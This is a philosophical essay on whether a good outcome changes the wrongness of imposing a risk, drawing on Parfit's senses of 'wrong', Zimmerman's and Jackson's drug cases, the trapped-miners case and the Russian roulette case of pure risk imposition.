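# Whether outcomes change the wrongness of imposing a risk

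## Three senses of "wrong" and four things an outcome might change

People impose a risk when they expose others to a chance of harm, as anyone who drives through a town does to its residents. Usually no harm results, and philosophers disagree about whether that affects the morality of the act. The ethics of risk is a fairly young field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that moral philosophers long considered only acts with definite, known results and left chance to decision theory, the formal study of choice.

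The encyclopedia's entry describes a bridge that a single, very heavy transport has to cross. Without reinforcement, there is a 50% risk that the bridge will fall. The people in charge decide not to reinforce it, the transport crosses, and the bridge holds. One natural reaction is that they did no harm, so nobody has anything to complain about. Another is that the decision was wrong when they made it and is still wrong even though the bridge held.

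Utilitarians, who judge acts by the good and bad they produce, have a theory to match each reaction. Actualists judge a risky choice by the value of what actually happens, while expected-utility theorists judge it by the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a collapse would destroy 100 units of value and reinforcing the bridge would use up 5. Leaving the bridge alone then had an expected loss of 0.5 × 100 = 50, ten times the loss from reinforcing it, and an actual loss of zero. The actualist has to call the decision right, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes is contrary to common moral intuitions. But most people who say "no harm done" have no theory of utility in mind, and they may disagree with the other side partly because the two use "wrong" in different senses.

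### Parfit's definitions

The idea that ignorance can lead to two conflicting moral verdicts on the same act is about a century old. Holly Smith, in *Subjective Rightness*, finds it in Bertrand Russell, C. D. Broad, H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross, and illustrates it with security guards in a skyscraper that an aeroplane has just hit. Tom believes that the lifts are about to fail, so he sends the office workers down the stairs. The lifts keep running, but the stairs take too long and the workers all die. Joan also believes that the lifts will fail, but she has a grudge against her ex-husband, so she tells the employees of his firm to take them. They all get out alive. Tom seems to have done the right thing given what he reasonably believed but a terrible thing given what happened, and the reverse seems true of Joan.

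Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), dealt with such cases by distinguishing several senses of "wrong" and defining each of them from a single "ordinary" sense. Jonathan Dancy and Daniel Muñoz set out the definitions in *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine. An act is

- wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense, supposing the agent knew all the morally relevant facts;
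- wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense, supposing the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true;
- wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense, supposing the agent's actual beliefs about the relevant facts were true.

Dancy and Muñoz complain that Parfit never explains the ordinary sense of "wrong", and suggest reading it as "mustn't be done". Kiesewetter (2012), in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, points to a passage where Parfit does say that we use it when we think about people who know all the morally relevant facts. The three senses coincide for such people, which is presumably why Parfit thought he could start there.

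He later adds a fourth, moral-belief-relative sense, in which an act is wrong if and only if the agent believes it to be wrong in the ordinary sense. Suppose a man believes that one should never be kind to anyone under eleven, but he gives a child a present anyway. He acts wrongly only in this fourth sense. He is mistaken about morality, whereas people who impose risks are more often unsure of the facts.

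The definitions are easier to apply to mistakes than to uncertainty. Tom was mistaken about the lifts, but the people in charge of the bridge believed that it had an even chance of falling, and that belief may have been accurate. Whether they acted wrongly in the evidence-relative sense depends on whether it is wrong, in the ordinary sense, to send a transport over a bridge that one knows has an even chance of falling. Most people would say it is, but their answer relies on a view about which known risks a person may run, and Parfit's definition does not include one. Kiesewetter thinks the problem is more serious, and that Parfit's own example of trapped miners is a counterexample to this way of defining the senses.

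For plain mistakes, though, the definitions work as Parfit intended. Dancy and Muñoz use the case of an adult who takes a sweet from a small child and throws it in the dirt for fun. They vary what is in the sweet and what the adult has noticed. The table applies Parfit's three main senses of "wrong" to their versions and, in the last row, to a version that changes one more fact.

| What the adult does | Fact-relative | Evidence-relative | Belief-relative |
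|---|---|---|---|
| Takes an ordinary sweet for fun | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Takes a sweet for fun; it contains a deadly poison, with no sign of it | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Kindly leaves the child a poisoned sweet, with no sign of the poison | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Leaves the child a poisoned sweet after reading the label "poisonous to infants" and failing to see the danger | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
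| Does the same, but the label is a misprint and the sweet is harmless | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |

In the second row, the adult is as selfish as in the first but saves the child's life. The last row is closest to the bridge case, since the adult ignored good evidence of danger and the child came to no harm. The people at the bridge, however, understood the danger, so their decision was also wrong in the belief-relative sense, if knowingly running such a risk is wrong. Risks that turn out harmless are almost automatically not wrong in the fact-relative sense, because someone who knew all the facts, including the outcome, would have had nothing to fear. The only way to reject that conclusion is to hold that exposing a person to a risk is itself morally relevant, whatever follows from it.

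### One sense or several

Dancy and Muñoz doubt that each kind of mistake needs its own sense of "wrong". One could instead keep a single sense and ask whether an act would be wrong given all the facts, given what the agent believes, given the evidence available to her, or given what we know, even if she doesn't. This covers everything in the table and also separates evidence that exists somewhere from evidence that the agent has. An inspector's report on the bridge, lying unread in another office, would bear on whether the act was wrong given the evidence that existed, but not on whether it was wrong given the evidence she had.

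"Given what she believes" has to mean "given *only* what she believes", and Dancy and Muñoz argue that nobody can say what "given only" means. Take the claim that, given only that she promised, she ought to do what she promised. It can't be about a world in which her promise is the only fact, because no such world is conceivable. It also can't be about a world with no other relevant facts, because she made the promise either freely or under duress, and that affects whether she should keep it. Ignoring the moral relevance of every other fact doesn't help either, because whether the promise binds her depends on that relevance.

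If that is right, the choice is between Parfit's list of senses and a list, which someone would have to make up, of separate terms of criticism from "outrageous" to "inappropriate". Dancy and Muñoz like neither option.

Their argument is strongest when the information is a single fact, but the people at the bridge knew much more than that. When they didn't know something, such as whether the driver had agreed to take the chance, they could treat it as uncertain and weigh the possibilities without pretending that there was no fact about it. This may not make "given only" usable for every purpose, but "wrong given the evidence" seems clear enough for judging risks, whether it is a separate sense of "wrong" or the usual sense applied to limited information.

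In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Peter Graham raises a different worry about distinguishing several senses of "wrong". He argues that a conscientious person who wonders what it would be wrong to do is asking one question, and that philosophers really do disagree about the answer. On objective views, obligation depends on the facts; on prospective views, it depends on the evidence; and on subjective views, it depends on the agent's beliefs. Parfit's vocabulary names each verdict but doesn't settle which one should guide a person who has to act.

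### Four questions about a lucky escape

"No harm done" can also be a reply to any of four questions: whether the act was wrong, how much blame the agent deserves, whether anyone was wronged or is owed something, and what can be inferred from the outcome about how large the risk was. Saying "the bridge held" can answer one of these questions and leave the other three open.

The safe crossing affects the decision's wrongness only in the fact-relative sense. Nothing that happened afterwards could change the beliefs and evidence that the people in charge had when they decided. So anyone who says that the outcome made the decision right must either mean "right" in the fact-relative sense or reject Parfit's distinctions.

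A person can act wrongly without deserving blame, and the reverse is also possible. In one of Graham's examples, a man leaves a cloakroom with somebody else's jacket, which is identical to his own, and he could not have known. On the objective view he has violated the owner's right and so acted wrongly, yet indignation at him would be inappropriate. In a more extreme example, Chen can help Gomez look for a wallet by switching on the light. She has no way of knowing that somebody has wired the switch to a bomb that would kill twenty people. An objectivist says that it would be wrong for Chen to flip the switch, but that she would deserve blame for not flipping it, since as far as she can tell she would be refusing to help for no reason.

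Smith uses a third security guard, Pete, to argue that we need more than the two ideas of whether an act was wrong given the facts and whether the agent is to blame. Pete thinks there is an 80% chance that the lifts will fail and a 50% chance that people on the stairs won't get out in time. He sends everyone down the stairs and they die, while the lifts would have saved them. Pete doesn't deserve blame, but this can't be because he believed, as Tom did, that his act was right given the facts, since he had no idea which route that was. He chose the better bet, and we need a standard of right and wrong that takes account of his uncertainty to say so.

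Parfit connects blame with the belief-relative sense, according to *Parfit on Moral Concepts* (2011), a summary of his chapter. He holds that a doctor who tries to kill a patient and accidentally cures him is as much to blame as a doctor whose patient dies. Other philosophers think results do affect blame, and this dispute is known as the debate over moral luck.

The risk also fell on the driver of the transport, who could have ended up in the river. Robert Nozick asked whether imposing even a slight probability of a rights-violating harm on someone also violates that person's rights. If it always did, nobody would be allowed to drive a car in a town where somebody else lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a weaker, prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, which other considerations can override. The saving on reinforcement probably could not override that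 right when the risk is one in two.

The driver might have this complaint even if he suffered no harm. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, argues that being put at risk is either never harmful in itself or harmful only in a small range of cases. If risk matters morally in a much wider range of cases, it can't matter because it is a harm. On that view, both of the opening reactions could be partly true. What the driver is owed is a separate question, and the outcome does affect the answer, because nobody owes him compensation for injuries he never had. Blame isn't a reliable guide to what people are owed either. The man from the cloakroom should give the jacket back even if he is blameless.

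The point at which we assess a complaint like the driver's also matters. Judging a risk ex ante means judging it from what people could know before the outcome. At that point, as Suikkanen puts it in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, those exposed do not yet know what the consequences will be for them. Judging it ex post means judging it with the outcome known.

Finally, an outcome is evidence about the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates uncertainty from risk using the example of a walker who doesn't know whether grass snakes are poisonous. She is uncertain, but she runs no risk of being poisoned by one, because the species has no poison. The bridge could have been similar, if it was sound and the estimate of 50% was too high. It's also possible that the estimate was right and everyone was lucky.

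One safe crossing can't establish the true risk, but it does provide evidence about it. Suppose that before the crossing an engineer thought it equally likely that the true risk was 50% and that it was 1%. The probability of a safe crossing was 0.5 if the risk was 50% and 0.99 if it was 1%. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in the lower figure should rise from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.5), or about 66%. That gives her good reason to reconsider the risk before the next transport, but it doesn't change what she knew when the first one set out.

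How much anyone learns from an outcome depends on what they already knew and how large the suspected risk was. The encyclopedia's entry contrasts a component whose failure rate engineers know from long, well-documented use with a new type for which they have only experts' estimates. Engineers learn very little from one more success with the first, but may learn something useful from one more with the second. When the risk is of a rare disaster, they learn little in either case. If the engineer had thought a risk of one in a thousand and a risk of one in a million equally likely, the safe crossing would have raised her confidence in the smaller figure from 50% to 50.025%.

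## A doctor choosing a drug and a rescuer choosing a mine shaft

The people in charge of the bridge had to decide before anyone knew whether it would hold. Philosophers disagree about whether facts that nobody knows can affect what a person ought to do, and they mostly use two examples to argue about it, a doctor choosing a drug and a rescuer choosing a mine shaft. Both want to do the right thing, not to save money, but they don't know enough to be sure of the best result.

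Michael Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), begins with a doctor called Jill. Her patient, John, has a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial, and she can give him one of three drugs. Drug A would in fact be best for him. Jill believes that drug B would be best. The evidence she has points to drug C, so she must have misread it. The drugs cost the same, and John has agreed to let her choose. Each of the three views of obligation picks a different drug:

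- On the objective view, Jill ought to give John drug A, which is in fact her best option.
- On the subjective view, she ought to give him drug B, which she believes is her best option.
- On the prospective view, in its first and roughest form, she ought to give him drug C, which is probably her best option given the evidence.

Zimmerman means "best" very loosely, so that each view is compatible with almost any moral theory. For a utilitarian, the best option is the one that does the most good, while for someone who thinks morality is about rights, it is the one that best respects rights.

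Graham's point that a conscientious person asks a single question goes back to Zimmerman. If a well-informed colleague told Jill that she objectively ought to give drug A, subjectively ought to give drug B and prospectively ought to give drug C, she would still have to ask which "ought" she ought to act on.

Jill needs a single answer before she acts, but people who judge her afterwards may have several purposes. In *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, Elinor Mason (2013) gives examples of what they might naturally say. A doctor who finds out that blood type determines which drug works might say that another drug would have been the right one, because she wants to do better next time. Her patient might say that she did the right thing, because he wants doctors to be rational. We might even say that a brainwashed army officer who followed his conscience did right "in that sense".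 Mason has some sympathy with all these uses, but thinks the prospective view is the best account of moral rightness.

W. D. Ross held the objective view in 1930 but had switched to the subjective view by 1939. Zimmerman illustrates one of Ross's arguments with a lucky success. Jill covers the three drugs with a cloth, reaches underneath and gives John the first one she touches. Even if it is drug A, she has acted unreasonably, and Ross held that an act can't be right unless it is reasonable. Zimmerman thinks Ross had an important insight, but he doesn't think this argument succeeds. Objectivists can reply that there is always a reason to do what is best, even if the agent doesn't know what that is. And even if the argument did refute the objective view, it wouldn't establish the subjective one.

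The subjective view also has serious problems. As Mason reports, Zimmerman objects that, on this view, people could always discover their obligations by introspection, anyone with no beliefs about what is best would have no obligations, and even Hitler would have acted rightly if he believed he was doing so. The view also implies that a careless driver who is convinced, against all the evidence, that he can't crash does nothing wrong by speeding through a town. Most of the debate has therefore been between the objective and prospective views.

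### A safe drug and two gambles

In Zimmerman's first case, Jill misreads her evidence. In the case that inspired it, which Frank Jackson published in 1991, she reads her evidence correctly but doesn't have enough of it. One drug will almost certainly relieve John's condition without fully curing it. Of two stronger drugs, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which.

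Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, works through a version of this case using Zimmerman's numbers: 50 for a complete cure, 40 for a partial cure, 0 for leaving John permanently ill and −100 for his death. As far as Jill knows, each strong drug is equally likely to cure or kill him, so the expected value of either is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25.

| Option | What Jill knows about the result | Expected value | Actual value |
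|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drug | Certain partial cure | 40 | 40 |
| Strong drug that will in fact cure | Cure or death, equally likely | −25 | 50 |
| Strong drug that will in fact kill | Cure or death, equally likely | −25 | −100 |
| No treatment | Certain permanent illness | 0 | 0 |

These values make John's death only twice as bad as his cure is good, which is strange for a skin complaint. They imply that Jill should gamble on a strong drug if its risk of killing him were below one in fifteen. With a more realistic figure for death, the case for the safe drug would be even stronger, and Zimmerman points out that the safe drug is the better choice on a wide range of values.

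The safe drug is certainly not the best option, so it can't be "probably the best" either. On the more developed prospective view, Jill should choose the option with the greatest "expectable value", which is roughly the expected value given the probabilities her evidence supports. The subjective view needs a similar revision, because Jill believes that one of the strong drugs would be better than the safe one. If it is wrong to do something when you believe you have a better option, it is wrong for her to choose the safe drug.

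The miners case has the same structure. In the version in Muñoz and Spencer's *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, 100 miners are trapped in shaft A, and shaft B is empty. Flood water is coming, and the rescuer can block one shaft. If she blocks the miners' shaft, they all survive. If she blocks the empty one, they all drown. If she blocks neither, the water spreads between the shafts and 10 miners die. She knows all this except which shaft the miners are in, and on her evidence the two are equally likely.

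If the rescuer guesses, either no one or 100 people will die, which is 50 on average. If she blocks neither shaft, 10 will certainly die. Guessing would lead to fewer expected deaths only if she were more than 90% sure of the right shaft. So she ought to block neither shaft on the prospective view, but shaft A on the objective view.

Suppose the rescuer guesses, blocks shaft A, and all 100 miners get out alive. On the objective view, this reckless guess was what she ought to have done, and it would have been wrong to block neither shaft and lose ten people. Likewise, if Jill picks one of the strong drugs at random and it cures John, she did what she ought to have done. Some objectivists accept this. Mason cites Fred Feldman, who discusses a case like Jackson's and insists that the doctor ought to prescribe whatever would actually be best. Objectivists can still call the rescuer reckless and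 blame her for gambling with people's lives, but they can't say that she ought not to have guessed.

In *The Case of the Miners*, Andrić (2013) argues that most of us would disagree with them even in hindsight. If we block a shaft without knowing where the miners are, and later find out they were in it, we still think we took too great a risk and acted wrongly. If we block neither shaft and later find out where they were, we still think we were right, even though someone died. Andrić contrasts this with Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother while trying to avoid doing either. His acts seemed right on the evidence he had, but he judged them wrong when he learned the truth.

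Andrić doesn't explain this contrast. One possible explanation is that Oedipus was mistaken about what he was doing, whereas the rescuers knew they might drown everyone. When Oedipus learns the truth, he discovers that he misunderstood his act, but the rescuers learn only that the risk they took turned out well. This doesn't fully help the prospective view, because its defenders have to say that Oedipus did nothing wrong and must explain his horror some other way.

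It can still sound true that the rescuer "ought" to have blocked shaft A. According to Andrić, we are saying that this would have been the best thing to happen, as when we say that an earthquake ought not to have happened. On this view, the rescuer can be delighted that everyone survived without having to conclude that she made the right choice.

### The conscientious person

Intuitions about these cases are unlikely to move someone like Feldman, but Zimmerman also argues from the premise that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong overall. If Jill is conscientious, she will prescribe the safe drug, because prescribing either of the others would be far too risky. But she knows that the safe drug is not her best option, so if the objective view is true, she knows that prescribing it is wrong. Since a conscientious person wouldn't knowingly do wrong, Zimmerman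 concludes that prescribing the safe drug isn't wrong and that the objective view is false.

In his later chapter *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness*, Graham argues that a conscientious person sometimes knowingly does wrong. She cares more about avoiding grave wrongs than slight ones, so she will do a slight wrong to avoid risking a grave one. As Hurka explains the idea, she can try to minimise the expected serious wrongness of what she does.

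Suppose we measure how wrong an option is by how far it falls short of the best one. The safe drug falls short by 50 − 40 = 10. The lethal drug falls short by 150 and the cure by nothing, so each strong drug has an expected wrongness of 75. In the mine, blocking neither shaft falls short by 10 lives, and guessing which shaft to block falls short by 50 on average. Graham's conscientious person therefore chooses the safe drug and blocks neither shaft, as Zimmerman's does.

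On this measure, the two of them will always make the same choice, because subtracting each option's value from the value of the best option can't change which option has the highest value on average. They disagree only about whether the safe choice was wrong and the lucky gamble right. That disagreement hardly matters to Jill while she is deciding what to do, but it matters a great deal to anyone judging a risk afterwards.

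Graham also denies that objective theories are useless to people who are uncertain. He imagines a person who cares only about her own well-being and comes to believe that it consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. On this theory, her well-being depends on the facts of her life, whatever she believes about them. When she is uncertain, she can still use the theory by working out how good each possible result would be for her and then applying a sensible theory of how to choose under uncertainty. Graham asks why a conscientious person can't do the same with an objective moral theory. If someone objects that this person would also be relying on a decision theory, he replies that applying any moral theory also requires logic.

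This seems right about guidance, but it implies that the successful gambler did what morality required and only broke a rule for choosing sensibly. If that rule isn't a moral one, "irrational" seems too weak a criticism of someone who risked 100 lives on a guess.

In *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), Richard Chappell agrees with Graham that the conscientious person ultimately cares about something objective that comes in degrees. But he finds it strange to call it wrongness, because we don't usually think of wrongness in degrees. He would say instead that some options are morally preferable to others. The safe drug would then be described as less preferable than the cure rather than "minorly wrong".

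Chappell also argues that avoiding wrongdoing can't be what a conscientious person ultimately cares about. Suppose you will soon be able to help somebody a lot, help a little or do nothing, and you have good reason to expect you will wrongly help only a little. You then learn that, through no fault of your own, you may lose the ability to help at all. If you do lose it, you will do nothing wrong, because you have no duty to do what you can't. A person whose ultimate aim was to avoid wrongdoing would have some reason to welcome this, but Chappell thinks a conscientious person would see only the loss. The argument is less of a threat to Zimmerman, who needs only the weaker claim that a conscientious person won't deliberately do wrong.

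Mason thinks Graham faces a dilemma. If we can weigh slight wrongs against grave ones, ranking acts by wrongness amounts to ranking them by badness, and Graham has restated the prospective view in clumsier terms. If we can't, nobody can tell whether avoiding a grave wrong is worth committing a slight one. The abstract of *Is Subjective Moral Truth Explanatorily Prior to Objective Moral Truth?* adds that how a person takes a risk matters even when the probability and degree of objective wrongness stay the same. For example, it presumably matters whether a doctor gambles after searching for something safer or gambles for fun. A sum of expected wrongness would not capture this difference.

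### A doctor who knows even less

Smith thinks that Zimmerman's argument from the conscientious person fails even without Graham's reply. Suppose Jill's evidence about moral philosophy makes it 99.998% likely that the objective view is true. She should then be almost certain that prescribing the safe drug is wrong, yet she clearly ought to prescribe it. Zimmerman allows that a conscientious person may sometimes risk doing wrong. Smith asks why the last 0.002%, which would make Jill believe outright that she is doing wrong, should make such a difference.

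Her more serious objection uses a second doctor, Harry, whose patient Renee has a tremor. If he does nothing, she could lose the use of her right foot. He can also prescribe one of two treatments. With one she could lose the use of her left hand, which would be worse, and with the other the use of her right hand, which would be worse still. Any of the three options might instead end in a cure. Harry has no idea of the probabilities, but a reliable senior colleague has told him that doing nothing does not have the greatest expectable value, without saying which treatment does.

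Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would do nothing, because he wouldn't risk one of Renee's hands. Yet on the prospective view Harry would know that this was wrong. By Zimmerman's own reasoning, we should then reject the prospective view and adopt a rule of making the worst possible result as mild as possible. Smith calls this "clearly a wild conclusion". Presumably another doctor might not know enough to follow the new rule either, so she concludes that the argument can't establish any view of obligation.

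Harry's choice is less obvious than Jill's. Smith suggests probabilities that the colleague might have in mind: a 90% chance that Renee will lose the use of her foot if Harry does nothing, but only a 1% chance that she will lose the use of a hand with one of the treatments. A good doctor would go back and ask which treatment it was. But if Harry can't find out, caution is at least reasonable, and that is enough to pose a problem for Zimmerman.

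Zimmerman answers that Harry ought to do whatever is prospectively best, whether or not he knows what that is. In an earlier article, *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?* (2006), he conceded that there may be no very helpful answer for people who don't know what they ought to do. Smith replies that the prospective view seemed attractive only because Jill could use it when she couldn't use the objective view.

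Mason accepts that if the test is whether people can follow a view, cases like Harry's count against the prospective view as much as Jackson's case counts against the objective one. She therefore relies on a different argument. In her example, a tennis player has three strategies. One will win her many points but lose the match. Of the other two, one will win the match and the other will lose it badly, and she doesn't know which is which. If only winning matters, she should gamble on one of those two. Mason calls the moral equivalent "bestness fetishism", the view that any result short of the best is worthless. But what matters in John's case is how well off he is, and he would be much better off partly cured than dead. Mason thinks that if we morally ought to promote what is good, and goodness comes in degrees, the right act must be a reasonable compromise between the possible good and the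 risk of harm.

Mason opens her article with a driver who speeds through a junction at night without stopping. Other cars are rare there, but the driver might not see one if it came, and a crash would probably kill someone. In fact, no car is coming. Mason treats risk as part of what determines whether an act is right, so whether the driver acts rightly depends on what it was reasonable to think about that junction, not on whether a car was actually coming.

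Mason says her argument doesn't cover every moral theory. Someone might believe in an absolute rule against killing, regardless of how much good or harm an act does. Suppose this person has three buttons and knows that the first will kill one person. They also know that one of the other two will kill 1,000 people and the other nobody, but not which is which. The rule forbids killing anyone, and it includes no second-best option for someone who can't tell how to obey it. Mason compares it to a sponge cake recipe in which brown sugar can replace white but nothing can replace the eggs.

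Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, makes a related point about Zimmerman's argument. On some theories, such as a Kantian one, an act is right if everyone could rationally act on the same principle. Prescribing the treatment with the best prospects would pass that test, and gambling with a patient's life probably wouldn't. The safe drug would then be Jill's best option on that theory, so even the objective view would recommend it. Kiesewetter proposes to define the dispute as one about which facts can be reasons for the agent. If only facts available to Jill count, the 50% risk of killing John weighs heavily against giving him a strong drug, and the unknown fact that it would cure him is no reason to give it.

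### When someone else knows more

Advice is the easiest case for objectivists to explain. Kiesewetter discusses a version of Jackson's case in which Jill can consult Jack, a colleague who knows which of the strong drugs is the cure. When she asks him what she ought to do, the natural answer is that she ought to prescribe that drug. Objectivists can say that this answer is true. But if Jill's obligation depends on her evidence, and her evidence still favours the safe drug, Jack's answer seems false.

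Zimmerman at first said that Jack's statement was untrue but morally justified. Mason thinks Jack is telling Jill what his own evidence supports, and that she would respond by asking him what that evidence is. Chappell points out that an adviser who knows only a little more than Jill could also say "you ought to" and name whichever drug had the highest expected value on the improved evidence. If so, the way we give advice doesn't support the objective view in particular.

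Kiesewetter wants Jack's answer to be true and to address the same question Jill was asking herself. He therefore bases what Jill ought to do on the evidence she would have when the time came to act, if she had done everything she had decisive reason to do until then. Jack is about to share what he knows, so she already ought to give John the cure. If Jack refuses to help, she won't have that evidence, and she ought to use the safe drug.

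This stops people who impose risks from lowering the standard by staying ignorant. If Jill could easily ask Jack but guesses instead, she can't defend herself by pointing to how little she knew, because she had decisive reason to ask.

Objectivists have a harder time explaining why their "ought" shouldn't always guide us when we know what it requires. Muñoz and Spencer point out that the rescuer in the mine can be certain that she objectively ought to block a shaft, because the shaft she ought to block is either A or B. Yet she would be foolish to act on this, because she doesn't know which one it is. They contrast her with the leader of a team looking for 100 climbers in one of two caves. He doesn't know which cave to try first, but he knows that bringing snowmobiles will save ten more lives in either case, so he should bring them. The difference is that snowmobiles make the result better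 wherever the climbers are, while blocking a shaft may save everyone or kill everyone. Muñoz and Spencer conclude that the value of the possible results should guide us, and that the objective "ought" has no special authority of its own.

### Two readings of "the facts"

On the objective view, and in Parfit's fact-relative sense of "wrong", whether an act is wrong depends only on the facts. The relevant facts could be what would actually result from each option, or the objective chance of each result at the time of the decision. An objective chance is a probability that doesn't depend on what anyone knows, such as the chance that a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour.

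Objectivists usually judge an act by its actual results. Hájek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, quotes Julian Savulescu and Dominic Wilkinson as saying that for consequentialists the right act is the one that "has the best consequences". Mason notes that Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies use objective probabilities instead, and she counts their theory as a form of prospectivism.

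In the mine case, both readings imply that the rescuer's lucky guess was right given the facts. The miners were already in shaft A when she blocked it, so there was no real chance that they would drown, and the 50% reflected only what she knew. The same is true of Jackson's drugs if their chemistry had already settled which one would cure John. But on the chance reading, the rescuer's guess was right because of where the miners already were when she acted, and their survival afterwards made no difference to whether it was right.

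To separate the readings, we need a risk whose outcome is still undetermined when the person acts. Suppose that a drug cures half of all patients and kills the other half, and that nothing about the patient or the drug determines which will happen. Jill gives it to John although she has the safe drug in her cupboard, and he is cured. If the facts include what actually resulted, she did the right thing. If they include only the chances at the time, she acted wrongly even though he was cured, because she exposed him to a 50% chance of death for a slightly better cure.

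| What happens | Right given the actual result? | Right given the objective chances? | Right given the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rescuer guesses the right shaft and everyone survives | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jill gives the undetermined drug and John is cured | Yes | No | No |
| Jill gives the undetermined drug and John dies | No | No | No |
| The evidence makes shaft B 99% likely, the rescuer blocks it, and the miners drown in shaft A | No | No | Yes |

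A good outcome can make an act right in the fact-relative sense only if the outcome is one of the facts. Parfit defines this sense by imagining an agent who knows all the morally relevant facts, but his definition leaves open whether she knows the future or only what is already settled.

The actual-result reading also has a problem when Jill chooses the safe drug. Whether her choice was wrong then depends on whether the undetermined drug would have cured John. If nothing determined that drug's effect, there may be no fact about whether it would have cured him, and so no answer to whether she acted wrongly. The chance reading avoids this problem because the chances were the same whichever drug she chose.

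Whether a bridge can carry a transport is normally fixed before the transport arrives. If the bridge held because its structure was sound, the 50% estimate reflected the ignorance of the people in charge, and on both readings sending the transport across was not wrong in the fact-relative sense. If there really was an even chance that the bridge would fall, they can claim to have been right only if the safe crossing itself counts as one of the facts.

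## Russian roulette played on a sleeping stranger

The people at the bridge were saving money, and the doctor and the rescuer were trying to help. Some people who impose risks have no such excuse. Suppose a man finds a stranger asleep. He puts one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at her head and pulls the trigger. The hammer falls on an empty chamber. He leaves without waking her, tells nobody and never does it again.

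Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed cases like this in her essay "Imposing Risks", and philosophers now call them cases of pure risk imposition. If the woman found out, she might become afraid, buy a lock or move house. Bowen points out that the shooter might then have harmed her by causing that fear and disruption. But she never finds out, so the risk is the only thing left to object to.

Nearly everyone thinks the man did something wrong. Bowen notes that his act is easy to judge wrong relative to the evidence, since it had a one-in-six chance of killing the stranger and he had nothing to gain. It is much harder to say what was wrong with it given all the facts. Once the cylinder had stopped, the bullet was in another chamber, so on either reading of "the facts" she was in no danger when he pulled the trigger. It is also an open question whether he wronged *her* or only did something he ought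 not to have done.

Martin Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, thinks the shot has several features of a rights infringement. The man's enjoyment, however great, couldn't justify it. The woman or a passer-by could legitimately have used force, even extreme force, to stop him. And unless he had a strong reason or excuse, the state could legitimately punish him.

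An account of what was wrong with this shot shouldn't also condemn everything else people do. In Martin Smith's example, a man puts bread in his toaster, which might conceivably start a fire that kills his neighbour. Suppose the probability of this is one in a billion. Now suppose the man with the revolver picks it at random from a pile of 167 million, only one of which has a bullet in it. The sleeper's risk of death is also about one in a billion, but few people would think the man's shot no worse than making toast.

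### Whether the risk is itself a harm

Many people think that the state may restrict only harmful conduct, and that defensive force must be proportionate to the harm it prevents. Bowen points out that if the shooter doesn't harm the sleeper, these people will struggle to explain why anyone may stop the shooter, let alone wound him.

Most philosophers in this debate follow Joel Feinberg, who understood a harm as a setback to somebody's interests. Stephen Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, distinguishes two tests for harm. We can compare the person's condition with what it was before, or with what it would have been if the other person had not acted. The sleeper seems no worse off on either comparison. She wakes up as healthy as she was when she went to bed, and as healthy as she would have been if the man had stayed at home.

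Claire Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that a person put at risk in this way is worse off, because people have an interest in avoiding unwanted risks. We prefer not to face a chance of harm, and it is bad for us when somebody thwarts our preferences. She means objective risk, measured by how often such acts lead to harm.

John Oberdiek objects that this depends on which preferences count. Our actual preferences are a poor guide to what is good for us, since a man may want a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become allergic to cherries. But if only fully informed preferences count, the risk seems to disappear, because a fully informed sleeper would know that the chamber was empty and have no reason to mind. Bowen replies, on Finkelstein's behalf, that a person can know everything about the odds without knowing the outcome, and that a sleeper who knew only the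 odds would certainly object.

Bowen rejects Finkelstein's view for a different reason. Dan hopes for snow only so that he can go skiing. It snows, but he never goes, so the snow does him no good. Likewise, most of us want to avoid risks only because we want to avoid harm. If that is why the sleeper would object to the shot, she got what she ultimately wanted when the chamber turned out to be empty. Some people may want to avoid risk for its own sake, but the shooter's act would matter morally even if the sleeper wasn't one of them.

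Treating risk as a harm also makes it hard to add harms up. Bowen imagines a person who exposes two victims to a risk of the same electric shock, with a probability of 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Suppose the shock reduces a victim's well-being by 100 units, and the risk reduces it by the expected loss. If neither victim gets a shock, the first has lost 50 and the second 25. If both do, the first has lost 150 and the second 125, although the shocks were identical. Finkelstein answers that the harm of the shock absorbs the harm of the risk, so each loses 100. But then getting the shock makes the first victim only 50 worse off and the second 75 worse off, which Bowen finds no easier to believe.

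Thomas Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, asks when a risk would harm the person exposed to it. In his example, Beth points a gun at Adam, who is sitting on a park bench and doesn't notice. She has connected the gun to a lottery machine with twenty balls, and it will fire if the machine draws number 13. Building the device doesn't harm Adam, because there is no risk until Beth switches it on. Once a ball has come out, the result is settled and no risk remains, so the risk could harm him only while the balls are tumbling. Rowe supposes that a perfect predictor can already tell at that point that 13 won't come up. A guardian of Adam's interests who knew this would pay nothing to remove the risk, so the risk doesn't seem to harm Adam even then.

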